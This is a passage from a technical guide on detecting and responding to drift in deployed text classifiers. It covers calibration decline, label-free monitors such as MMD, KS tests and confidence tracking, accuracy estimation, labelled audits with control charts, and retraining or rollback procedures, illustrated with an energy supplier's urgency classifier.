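The calibration slope measures whether probabilities are too extreme. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 83%, and a predicted 10% to about 17%.

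| System | AUC: validation | AUC: first 6 months | AUC: later | Slope: validation | Slope: first 6 months | Slope: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually fails first. The evidence is clearest for systems A and B, where the calibration slope fell by 0.13 within six months while AUC fell by 0.01. In system D, AUC fell by 0.03 in the same period and by 0.07 overall, so a team that watched only calibration could have underestimated the problem. Because the two measures are on different scales, "first" can only mean the first to change by more than its margin of error.

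The self-harm detector failed in the opposite order. At the regional hospital, its PR AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.78 while its probabilities remained well calibrated overall. Because the notes were pooled over ten years, opposite calibration errors in different years could have cancelled out, but the result is still a reason not to assume that Kopanitsa's order holds for text. In earlier probe experiments, false-positive rates rose while AUC barely changed, which is closer to the pattern in systems A and B. A team therefore needs to check both the classifier's ranking and its errors at the decision threshold.

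Kopanitsa also found that calibration worsened as more input fields were missing or arrived late, while changes in patient demographics had little connection with calibration. The study can't establish cause, because missing data and poor calibration increased over the same months. A text classifier usually has one main input rather than separate laboratory fields, but an export that cuts off long messages could have a comparable effect.

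Live use can also distort the labels. Suppose a system correctly warns that a patient is deteriorating, and the ward team treats the patient in time to avoid intensive care. The outcome data then show no transfer to intensive care, so the warning counts as a false alarm. Measured precision may therefore fall as the system becomes more useful. Annotators who judge only a note's content avoid this problem, which is one advantage of text classification over outcome prediction.

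### Why published cases are few

According to *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, researchers should study models in deployment after testing them at other institutions, but they rarely do. The test at another institution then becomes the final check before release.

One reason is the time labelling takes. One person working full-time at Rozova and colleagues' rate would need more than three years to label all the regional hospital's notes. Privacy is another reason. Gallifant and colleagues could not release their notes because removing personal details would have damaged the text they were studying. Organisations may also not want to publicise their errors. Kopanitsa kept the four systems anonymous to protect the institution's confidentiality.

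Outside medicine, long records with checked labels are even harder to find. Companies hold the moderation queues and customer messages, and have little to gain from publishing their error rates. In a rare study of live traffic, annotators checked a Polish safety classifier's flags on 3,000 real user prompts, but the study covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether the classifier got worse.

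Published cases are not a random sample, and selection could bias them in either direction. A sudden failure makes a more interesting paper than two years of stable performance, and the pandemic prompted much of the work on drift. The published cases may therefore exaggerate how often classifiers decline. But teams that check their systems are probably more careful than average, and in the self-harm, cancer and Hungarian studies, members of the team that built the system also evaluated it. Teams that evaluate their own systems may be slower to publish an embarrassing result. A system that fails early may also be withdrawn before anyone has collected enough data for a study.

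Kopanitsa's selection rules add a less obvious bias by excluding systems that operators had retrained or given a new threshold. Some of those systems may have declined so badly that someone noticed, while others may have stayed accurate because they were updated regularly.

If teams publish failures and successes at different rates, the apparent failure rate can be far from the true one. Suppose 30 of 100 classifiers in use lose a lot of accuracy. If teams publish half of these failures and a tenth of the successes, readers see 15 failures and 7 successes, an apparent failure rate of 68%. If teams publish a tenth of the failures and half of the successes, readers see 3 failures and 35 successes, an apparent rate of 8%. Nobody knows the real publishing rates, so counting published cases can't show how often deployed classifiers fail.

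## Monitoring without new labels

Labelling new texts is slow, so a team may want a monitor that can warn of problems without new labels. Such a monitor uses only the incoming texts and the classifier's outputs, so it can run on every text from the day of release. The team can compare new texts with old ones, track the classifier's predictions or confidence, or try to estimate its accuracy.

### Comparing new texts with old ones

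The energy supplier could take a reference batch of 500 messages from its April-to-June collection and a batch of 500 from the current week. It would convert each message into an embedding, then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of messages within each batch with the similarity of messages across batches.

A function called a kernel gives the similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b*. A common choice is

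k(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set σ to the median distance between points in the two batches combined. With *m* reference embeddings *x* and *n* new embeddings *z*, the squared MMD is estimated by

MMD² = [1/(*m*(*m* − 1))] Σ k(*x_i*, *x_j*) + [1/(*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ k(*z_i*, *z_j*) − [2/(*mn*)] Σ k(*x_i*, *z_j*),

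where the first two sums leave out the pairs that match a message with itself. Suppose the average similarity is 0.42 within the reference batch, 0.45 within the new batch and 0.40 across the two. Then MMD² is 0.42 + 0.45 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.07. If both batches came from the same distribution, it would be close to zero.

A permutation test shows whether 0.07 is more than chance would produce:

1. Pool the 1,000 messages, shuffle them and deal them into two new batches of 500.
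2. Calculate MMD² for the shuffled batches.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count how many shuffled values are at least 0.07. If there are 12, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013.

Even if nothing changed, a weekly test at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year. Shuffling also assumes that the messages are independent. If one power cut brings 40 messages from the same street, the test may raise an alarm about an ordinary event. With very large batches, the test also detects differences too small to matter.

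*Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (Khaki, Aditya and colleagues, 2023) applied MMD to real drift at Amazon. The researchers trained a classifier to decide whether a sentence is about shopping, using about 800,000 labelled sentences, far more than a small project would have. They compared each month of about three years of later data with the development data. The correlation between monthly MMD and AUC was −0.65, so MMD accounted for about 43% of the variation in AUC. Part of this correlation may exist only because MMD rose and AUC fell over the same years. The study doesn't report false alarms, misses or delays.

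In a separate simulation, Khaki and colleagues changed only the share of positive texts in sets of news articles and reviews. MMD rose as the share moved away from its original 50%. A high MMD can therefore mean that one class has become more common, even if the classifier recognises both classes as well as before.

An alarm is easier to investigate if it points to particular texts. *DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that IBM built into Watson OpenScale, its product for supervising deployed models. The monitor uses a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct embeddings of the training texts. It marks a new text as drifted if the network reconstructs its embedding badly, then hides one word at a time to find which words contributed most to the drift.

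Madaan and colleagues simulated drift by swapping whole datasets. With both sources weighted equally, the monitor trained on insurance reviews distinguished other insurance reviews from news articles with 94.7% accuracy and from restaurant reviews with 81.6% accuracy. They didn't measure whether a classifier made more errors on the texts the monitor flagged.

### Tracking the classifier's predictions

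A simpler monitor counts the predicted classes. The supplier's urgency classifier flagged 60 of the 500 test messages. Suppose it flags 85 of the next 500. If the underlying rate were the same, we would expect 72.5 flagged messages in each batch. Pearson's chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the flagged and unflagged messages in both batches. The total is 5.0, which gives a p-value of 0.025.

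Counting flags ignores how far each score lies from the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two batches using all their scores. For every possible value, it computes the share of scores in each batch at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

Rabanser and colleagues compared such tests on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They simulated shifts with changes such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing many examples of one class. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

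| What the test compares | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, with KS tests | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Images compressed by an untrained network, with MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw images, with MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Predicted classes, with a chi-squared test | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| A second classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

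The classifier's own probabilities, which any team already has, worked best for detecting shifts. But this method still missed more than half of the shifts with 100 images and about a fifth with 10,000. Removing examples of one class was especially hard to detect. It was detected 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. The supplier received 5,000 messages in three months, so collecting 100 would take about two days and collecting 10,000 would take six months.

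The tests also flagged harmless shifts. In one dataset, the reference photographs showed objects from one range of angles and the new ones showed them from the opposite side. The tests detected this difference, although it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The tests also found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which the sixes slant slightly differently. Rabanser and colleagues left text to future work, so these detection rates may not hold for messages.

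### Two explanations for the same drop

Even a change too large to be due to chance can have opposite explanations. Suppose 30% of messages are complaints, and the supplier's new complaints classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. It flags 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 30.5%, of all messages. A few months later, it flags only 10%.

If only the class mix changed, recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f* are the same as before. The new share of complaints is then

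(flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05),

or 5.9%. Customers are complaining much less.

If the share of complaints and the false-positive rate stayed the same, recall must have fallen to (0.10 − 0.70 × 0.05) / 0.30, or about 0.22. In this case, customers are complaining as often as before, perhaps in shorter messages from the new app, but the classifier misses most of their complaints. The table shows what happens to 1,000 messages in each case.

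| | Complaints | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 300 | 270 | 35 | 30 | 93.5% |
| Only the class mix changed | 59 | 53 | 47 | 6 | 94.7% |
| Only recall changed | 300 | 65 | 35 | 235 | 73.0% |

The classifier flags 100 messages in both later cases, so the count can't distinguish them. An MMD test might not help either, because the distribution of texts has changed in both. Labeling 50 unflagged messages would quickly show which case applies, since about 13 would be complaints if recall had fallen, and probably none if the class mix had changed.

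Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an explanation for a change in how often a classifier flags messages. Suppose a complaint classifier wrongly flags 5% of messages that aren't complaints. It would flag 5% of messages even if nobody complained, so if it flagged only 3%, a change in class mix could not be the whole cause.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this limit. Without further assumptions, a team can work out a classifier's accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data and the new unlabelled texts together determine p(y|x), the probability of each label for a given text. In their example, the same unlabelled data could have come from either covariate shift or label shift. The classifier's error rate differs between the two cases, so no method can estimate it correctly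 in both.

Pure concept shift changes the correct labels without changing the messages, as when a team adopts a new rule for what counts as urgent. A frozen classifier's embeddings, predictions and confidence depend only on the messages, so they stay the same too. A monitor that uses only these data therefore cannot detect the new errors, however many messages it receives.

A correction that assumes pure label shift can make a classifier perform worse if the assumption is wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a study of detectors for failures of AI alignment, tried a standard correction that estimates the share of positives without labels. The correction starts with a guess at the share, adjusts every predicted probability to match it, takes the average as the new guess, and repeats. The median F1 across benchmarks was 0.706 without the correction and 0.571 or 0.690 with it, depending on the first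 guess. Setting the threshold on ten labelled texts from each benchmark raised the median to 0.793.

### Confidence and entropy

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its predicted class. Entropy measures uncertainty. With two classes and a predicted probability *p*, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy of a binary classifier's prediction is 1 bit when *p*, the probability it assigns to one class, is 0.5, 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.9, and 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.99. A monitor averages confidence or entropy over each batch and raises an alarm if the classifier has become less certain. This works if unfamiliar texts mostly get scores near 0.5.

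Bansal and Gangwani (2025) tested the idea on real drift in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, running three existing sentiment models on 9,874 tweets from the pandemic and 2,405 Reddit posts from around the 2020 US election. During the pandemic, accuracy fell by as much as 23.4%, while average confidence fell by at most about 13%. During the election, the largest falls were 15.6% in accuracy and 7.7% in confidence.

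They also tracked measures such as the share of posts assigned to the most common predicted class and how often the predicted sentiment changed from one post to the next. The predicted sentiment changed 56.5% of the time during events and 47.3% at other times. Such a difference isn't necessarily a sign of error, because an election can change people's feelings as well as the model's accuracy.

Bansal and Gangwani report that their method detected 100% of the drift, compared with 25% to 75% for four methods based on embeddings or word counts. The evidence is weak, since all the detection rates are multiples of 25%, which suggests very few test cases. They also give the 23.4% fall in accuracy as their own method's sensitivity, but calculating that fall requires labels. They don't report false alarms or how quickly the method detected drift.

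Confidence can also stay high after a classifier has stopped working. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a balanced set of 10,000 online comments. They trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings of the comments, then simulated a model update by adding random noise to the embeddings. AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, and accuracy was 51.7%. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8.

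A classifier can be confident and wrong because noise can push a score far past the threshold in the wrong direction, and any score far from the threshold counts as a confident answer.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused the collapse as tiny, equivalent to turning each embedding by about 1°, but their formula for random noise implies roughly 30°. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. Sahoo and colleagues also caution that real updates may cause different kinds of drift. The real updates that Shire and Kim tested changed AUC by less than 0.01 at the layers they had selected for their probes. The simulation therefore shows that monitoring confidence can miss such a collapse, but not how often an update would cause one.

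The largest falls in average confidence were almost the same in these two studies, at 13% and 14%, but accuracy fell by no more than about a quarter in the first, while the classifier in the second became useless. The number of errors therefore can't be calculated from the size of the fall in confidence.

### Several monitors on the same comments

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of monitor on a toxicity classifier based on DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of BERT. One test used a real shift over time, from earlier online comments to comments from 2017. Another simulated a sudden change by training the classifier on one dataset and testing it on another, whose creators had deliberately collected hard-to-detect hate speech.

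The table shows how much each measure differed from its level on the original validation data, and the last two columns show the alarms. The first row is a distance between the two sets of texts, calculated from short character sequences. The measures in the last two rows require labels or other human annotations.

| Monitor | Alarm threshold | Later comments | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
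| Distance between the texts | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Average entropy | 0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Average predicted probability of toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Share of comments predicted to be toxic | not stated | −0.001 | +0.165 (alarm) |
| Share of comments that attack an identity group | 0.005 | +0.033 (alarm) | no annotations |
| Share of comments that are toxic but missed | 0.005 | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

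On the later comments, only the monitors that use human annotations raised an alarm. Xin and colleagues conclude that general measures of drift can miss changes that matter for safety. But the classifier's recall was 0.845, only slightly below the 0.85 that the team had set its threshold to reach. Even if recall stays the same, missed toxic comments can make up a larger share when toxic comments become more common. The lack of an alarm from the other monitors may therefore have been reasonable, at least with respect to recall.

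The classifier did much worse on the different dataset, where recall fell to 0.711 and accuracy was only 55.7%. All three monitors based on the classifier's outputs raised an alarm, but the distance between the texts stayed just below its threshold of 0.30. A threshold of 0.27 would have raised an alarm. Xin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and tested each on only two shifts, so the experiment can't give a false-alarm rate. They also compared complete batches, so there is no detection delay to measure.

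### Estimating accuracy

An estimate of accuracy would be more useful than an alarm, because the supplier could weigh it against the cost of relabelling. If a classifier's probabilities were well calibrated on the new texts, its average confidence would equal its accuracy. But in the simulation by Sahoo and colleagues, using average confidence as the estimate would have given 73% when the true accuracy was 51.7%.

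Garg and colleagues propose a different method, called average thresholded confidence (ATC). The supplier would carry it out as follows:

1. Score the 500 labelled validation messages and record the confidence of each prediction.
2. Count the errors. Suppose there are 30, or 6%.
3. Find the confidence level that exactly 30 of the validation messages fall below. Suppose it is 0.71.
4. Score a batch of unlabelled app messages and count how many have a confidence below 0.71. If there are 140 in 1,000, the estimated error is 14% and the estimated accuracy is 86%.

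The method requires only that the share of messages with confidence below 0.71 still matches the error rate after the texts change. The 30 messages with the lowest confidence don't have to be the 30 that the classifier got wrong. If the classifier makes many confident errors on the app messages, the method will overestimate its accuracy.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on two text datasets with natural shifts, using a fine-tuned DistilBERT. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. For all three rows, they first calibrated the classifier's probabilities on the validation data.

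| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| ATC, using confidence | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Disagreement between two models | 17.9 | 16.7 |

In the last method, a team trains two models with different seeds and uses their disagreement rate as the estimated error. But the models can agree on a wrong answer, especially if both have learned the same shortcut.

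ATC was the most accurate method on both datasets, but with an average error of 7 points it could miss a serious decline. On images that contained new kinds of objects within familiar classes, its estimates were often off by more than 10 points. Small projects also have less certain validation results. With 500 validation messages and 30 errors, the measured error rate has a standard error of 1.1 points before any shift occurs, and the ATC threshold depends on that rate.

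In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present D3M, a method that uses disagreement between models, rather than estimated accuracy, to decide whether to raise an alarm. D3M is meant to ignore harmless shifts. They report few false alarms on such shifts and calculate how many examples D3M needs to detect harmful ones reliably. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset.

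A team can also use a classifier's accuracy losses on other domains to predict its loss on a new one. Elsahar and Galle describe a 2019 method for this in *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models*. The team first labels evaluation sets from several other domains and measures how much accuracy the classifier loses on each. It then fits a line that relates this loss to how much each domain's texts differ from the training texts. For a new domain, the team calculates this difference without labels and uses the line to predict the accuracy loss.

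Elsahar and Galle simulated more than 500 changes of domain and fitted lines to predict a classifier's drop in accuracy from the amount of shift. With the best measure of shift, predictions for sentiment classifiers were off by 2.15% on average. The same amount of shift affected different models differently, so each model needs its own line. The line may also fail for an unfamiliar kind of shift. When Garg and colleagues fitted a similar line using shifts within familiar kinds of objects, its predictions for unfamiliar kinds were off by 13 points.

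### Models trained to find errors

A second model can also judge the classifier's decisions one at a time. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) calls this a correctness model. Given a text and the decision of a guardrail (a classifier that screens the inputs to an AI system), it predicts whether the decision is right. The model is designed for services where privacy rules forbid staff from reading users' texts.

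Faulkner and colleagues ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attacks and harmless prompts. This simulates a move to new traffic, but none of the texts came from a deployed service. The table gives percentages, averaged over the left-out datasets, for a version that gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fixed instructions and ten labelled examples.

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Wrong decisions found | Alarms that were correct |
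|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 58% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 60.8% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 62.0% | 73.5% |

The correctness model missed 30% to 39% of the wrong decisions, and about 25% to 40% of its alarms were false. With only two classes, judging whether a decision is right amounts to choosing a label, so this version uses a large general model to check a smaller classifier.

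The false alarms would be a bigger problem for a more accurate classifier. The last row implies that the correctness model flagged roughly 10% of the correct decisions. If it did the same for a classifier with 94% accuracy, and still flagged 62% of the errors, it would raise about 13 alarms per 100 messages, of which fewer than 4 would point to real errors.

Smaller correctness models take less compute to run but find fewer errors. One that used only embeddings found 29% to 49% of the wrong decisions. Faulkner and colleagues also tried replacing the embeddings with noisy fingerprints, for services where even a machine isn't allowed to read the text, and the model then found only 14% to 29%.

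Some of the smaller models gave a probability that each decision was right. Even the best calibrated had an average calibration error of about 21 percentage points on left-out datasets. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using these probabilities to rank decisions, not to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. In their tests, with the best rankings, a team could accept 37.5% to 52% of decisions at an error rate of 15%, compared with 33% to 44% across all decisions. They found the cut-offs for accepting decisions using the test texts' labels, which a team monitoring new traffic wouldn't have.

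### Rescoring old texts after a model update

Monitoring is easier when only the underlying language model changes. A team can keep some old texts, score them before and after the update, and compare the results. The texts and their correct labels stay the same, so any difference must come from the model.

Shire and Kim tested monitoring without new labels on real updates to public models. They kept harmless prompts with their old scores, then estimated how each update would change the false-positive rate of a frozen probe. Their check assumes the scores are normally distributed and estimates the rate from their mean and standard deviation. For example, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean score. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and the estimated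 rate rises to 3.4%. The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

They compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. They counted an update as harmful if the false-positive rate measured on separate prompts at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check | Harmful changes detected | False alarms among other changes |
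|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| KS test on the scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| ATC, adapted to the threshold | 47.9% | under 10.2% |
| Fall in AUC | 1.9% | 0% |

The KS test detected the most harmful changes but also raised an alarm for nearly half of the others, because it responds to any change in the scores. The estimated-rate check raises an alarm only if the new mean and standard deviation of the scores imply a large change in the false-positive rate. Its results may be less certain than 156 cases suggest, since many of the cases are different layers of the same models. A team can run the check before the updated model goes into service, so there is almost no delay.

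These checks need no new labels, but they need stored texts that the team knows to be harmless. They can't detect a change in what users write, because the stored texts stay the same. They also don't measure recall. After one update of a Mistral model, the frozen probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous level, which could look like an improvement. But its recall also fell, from 0.74 to 0.37, and measuring that loss required labelled harmful prompts.

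## Monitoring with new labels, and deciding what to do

The most direct way to learn a deployed classifier's error rate is a random audit. The team draws live texts at random, has people label them without seeing the classifier's answers, and compares the classifier's accuracy on these texts with its score at release. If the annotators apply the current labelling rule, an audit can detect concept shift, which label-free monitors can't. An alarm from a label-free monitor is a good reason for an extra audit, but a team that audits only after alarms will miss failures that don't trigger one.

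### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a classifier was 90% accurate at release. The team wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 85%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of labels it needs is

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²,

where *p*₀ is 0.90 and *p*₁ is 0.85. The constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 253 labels. At 90% accuracy the team would expect about 25 errors among them, and it raises an alarm if it finds 34 or more.

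Smaller falls are much more expensive to detect because the difference in the denominator is squared. A fall to 88% takes about 1,470 labels.

The formula also assumes that the 90% release score is exact. If that score came from a test split of 500 texts, it is uncertain, and the audit needs about 455 labels instead of 253 to detect a fall of five points.

Recall on a rare class is the hardest quantity to audit. After the energy supplier opened its emergency phone line, only 2% of written messages were urgent. To detect a fall in recall from 90% to 85%, the supplier needs 253 urgent messages, so it would have to label about 12,650 messages in all. Those messages would take seven and a half months to arrive at 5,000 a quarter, and labelling them would take up to 250 hours at the rate the self-harm team estimated for short notes.

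### Labelling flagged texts more often

Stratified sampling requires fewer labels. It divides the texts into groups and labels a larger share of the texts in the groups that matter most. Suppose the supplier receives 10,000 messages in six months and the classifier flags 300 of them.

| | Messages | Labelled | Urgent among the labelled | Estimated urgent in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 150 | 80 | 160 |
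| Not flagged | 9,700 | 400 | 2 | 48.5 |

To estimate recall, the supplier has to scale the number of urgent messages found in each labelled sample up to the full size of its group. That gives 160 / (160 + 48.5), or 77%. If it pooled the 550 labelled messages instead, it would count 80 of 82 urgent ones as caught and report a recall of 98%. That figure is too high because the supplier labelled half of the flagged messages but only about 4% of the others.

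Weighting removes the bias, but the recall estimate is still very uncertain because it depends on only two missed messages found among 400. The 95% interval for that rate alone gives a recall anywhere from 48% to 96%. The supplier does now have a good estimate of precision.

It could improve the recall estimate by labelling more of the unflagged messages that score just below the threshold, where most of the missed ones probably are. But it must still sample some with very low scores, because weighting works only if every text has a known chance of selection above zero. The self-harm detector scored some genuine cases close to zero, and an audit of borderline notes would have missed them.

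### Control charts and repeated tests

A team that tests every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes and the audits are independent. Testing at 5%/12 instead keeps that chance below 5%, but each audit then needs about 477 labels rather than 253 to detect a fall to 85%.

Control charts, which factories have long used to track defects, are designed to account for repeated checks. Suppose the supplier audits 100 messages a month and expects 90 correct answers. The standard deviation is 3, so a chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations signals when fewer than 81 are correct. False alarms occur in about one in 500 months. But if accuracy falls to 85%, the chart has only about an 11% chance of signalling in any month, so the average wait for a signal is more than nine months.

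A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses. If *e* is the number of errors in this month's 100 messages, the supplier updates a running total *S*:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *e* − 12.5).

The 12.5 is halfway between the 10 errors expected at 90% accuracy and the 15 expected at 85%. If the supplier finds 14, 16, 13 and 17 errors in four successive months, *S* is 1.5, 5, 5.5 and then 10. None of these months would cross the simpler chart's limit. With an alarm at *S* = 10, CUSUM has roughly the same false alarm rate as the simpler chart and detects a fall to 85% in about five months on average.

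Another design, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, tracks an average that gives recent results more weight. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes several standard drift detectors that build on these charts, including Page–Hinkley, which uses a cumulative sum, and ECDD, which uses an EWMA chart.

Within a single audit, a sequential test lets the team stop labelling as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The classical one, the sequential probability ratio test, starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.15/0.10 for each error and by 0.85/0.90 for each correct answer. The team concludes that accuracy has fallen if the ratio reaches 16, and that it hasn't if the ratio drops to 0.21. These limits correspond to the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as before. On average the test takes about 123 labels if accuracy is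 still 90% and 156 if it is 85%, though some runs take more than the 253 labels a fixed-size test needs.

Stopping a comparison early without a rule that accounts for repeated checks is a common mistake. Checking repeatedly raises the rate of wrong rejections above that of a single check. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own system, which compares a new model with the old one at several interim points and discards the new one if it falls behind by a fixed margin. The remedies they name are alpha spending, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks, and a confidence sequence, which is an interval that stays valid however often the team checks.

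### Acting only on the surest cases

A team can also limit the damage from errors through selective prediction, in which the classifier decides only when its score is high enough and the remaining texts go to people. The share of texts that the classifier decides is its coverage.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how many labels it takes to certify such a system. The team labels a random sample of the texts the classifier would handle, counts the errors, and calculates the highest error rate consistent with that count. If this upper bound is below the target, the system passes.

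If the target precision is 90% and the true error rate is 5%, a classifier has an 80% chance of being certified with 179 labelled texts. Certifying fifty categories at once takes 450 texts per category, or 13,407 per category if the true error rate is 9%, just inside the target. A small project can therefore certify a classifier whose precision is well above the target, but not one that barely meets it.

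The certificate applies only to the distribution the labels came from. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the distribution changes, using CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the assistant's functions.

One experiment raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, from about 6% in the evaluation pool. The old threshold then gave a precision of 75.3%. The labelled sample was then reweighted to resemble the new mix. With the true proportions, precision recovered to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%, so people would have to handle more than half of the requests. With estimated proportions, coverage was 68.7% and precision was 86.7%, below the target.

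Part of the disadvantage comes from having fewer labels. The exact method discards labelled examples until the mix is right, so raising the share of out-of-scope requests from 6.25% to 30% leaves only about a fifth of the sample.

Another simulation changed the relation between inputs and labels by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. The requests stayed the same, so reweighting could not correct for the change. With a 5% change, a threshold set on new labels brought precision back to 91.3% at a coverage of 51.7%. With a 10% change, no threshold passed, and the system sent every request to people.

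Their monitor was slow to detect these changes. It detected a change of 2.5% "within 2,000 probes" only 11.3% of the time. Priye and colleagues don't define "probe", but they don't mean a classifier trained on activations. The monitor labels 5% of traffic and checks two signals at 40 points, so it had 2,000 labels if a probe is a labelled request, but only about 100 if a probe is any request. The low detection rate fits 100 better, because a rise in error from 5% to 7.5% is about one standard error with 100 labels but five with 2,000. A team therefore can't use this result to work out how many labels it needs, but the result does show that a system can handle a lot of traffic before this kind of audit detects a small change.

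### Matching the response to the change

The right response to a drift alarm depends on what caused the shift, which the alarm doesn't identify. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a website. Visits by younger users suddenly drop, and a drift monitor raises an alert. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the traffic, the team should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed what younger users do, the team should retrain the model. If a change in the data format has corrupted the input, engineers must repair the pipeline. The statistics look the same in all three cases, so the team has to check campaign dates, error logs and market news.

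The table lists the responses that fit the main kinds of change in a text classifier.

| What changed | Response | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Only the class proportions | Move the threshold | An estimate of the new proportions |
| The scores are too high or too low, but rank texts as well as before | Recalibrate | A modest labelled sample |
| New kinds of text that the classifier handles badly | Retrain | Labelled examples of the new texts |
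| The labelling rule | Relabel the affected old texts and retrain | Annotators who know the new rule |
| A recent update made the model worse | Roll back to the previous version | A stored copy of that version |
| The input is corrupted | Repair the pipeline | Logs and checks on the input |
| The cause is unclear | Alert people and audit | Staff time |

When only the class mix changes and the scores were well calibrated, the correction is simple arithmetic. The supplier's share of urgent messages fell from 10% to 2%, which multiplies each message's odds of being urgent by 9/49. To keep flagging only messages that are more likely urgent than not, the supplier must raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.84. It might decide not to, because a higher threshold would lower recall, and missing a gas leak is much worse than 22 needless flags.

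Recalibration adjusts all the scores with a simple function, such as

log-odds of the new probability = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the old one.

The team only has to fit *a* and *b*, which takes far fewer labels than retraining. As long as *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the texts, so a classifier that has started to rank urgent messages below harmless ones has to be retrained.

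After a rule change, some old labels may need correcting before the classifier is retrained. If the supplier adds 500 new messages in which a loss of heating counts as urgent to 4,000 old ones in which it doesn't, the training set will have conflicting labels for similar messages. Staff can search the old messages for heating and relabel only those. If only the texts have changed, the old labels are still correct, though they may add little. In the Ukrainian court data, training on recent decisions alone did nearly as well on new cases as retraining through all three periods.

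### A framework for retraining, alerting and rolling back

Sadeghian and colleagues turned three of these responses into an automatic procedure for models that receive a continuous stream of data. It works as follows:

1. A drift detector raises a flag.
2. The system retrains only if at least 70% of the planned training window has labels and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the current model.
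3. The retrained model first handles a fifth of the traffic, then all of it, while the system compares its answers with the old model's. Engineers call such a trial a canary deployment.
4. If the new model does worse than the old one by a set margin or the input looks corrupted, the system rolls back. After corruption, it blocks retraining until the input has been clean for a while or a time limit expires.

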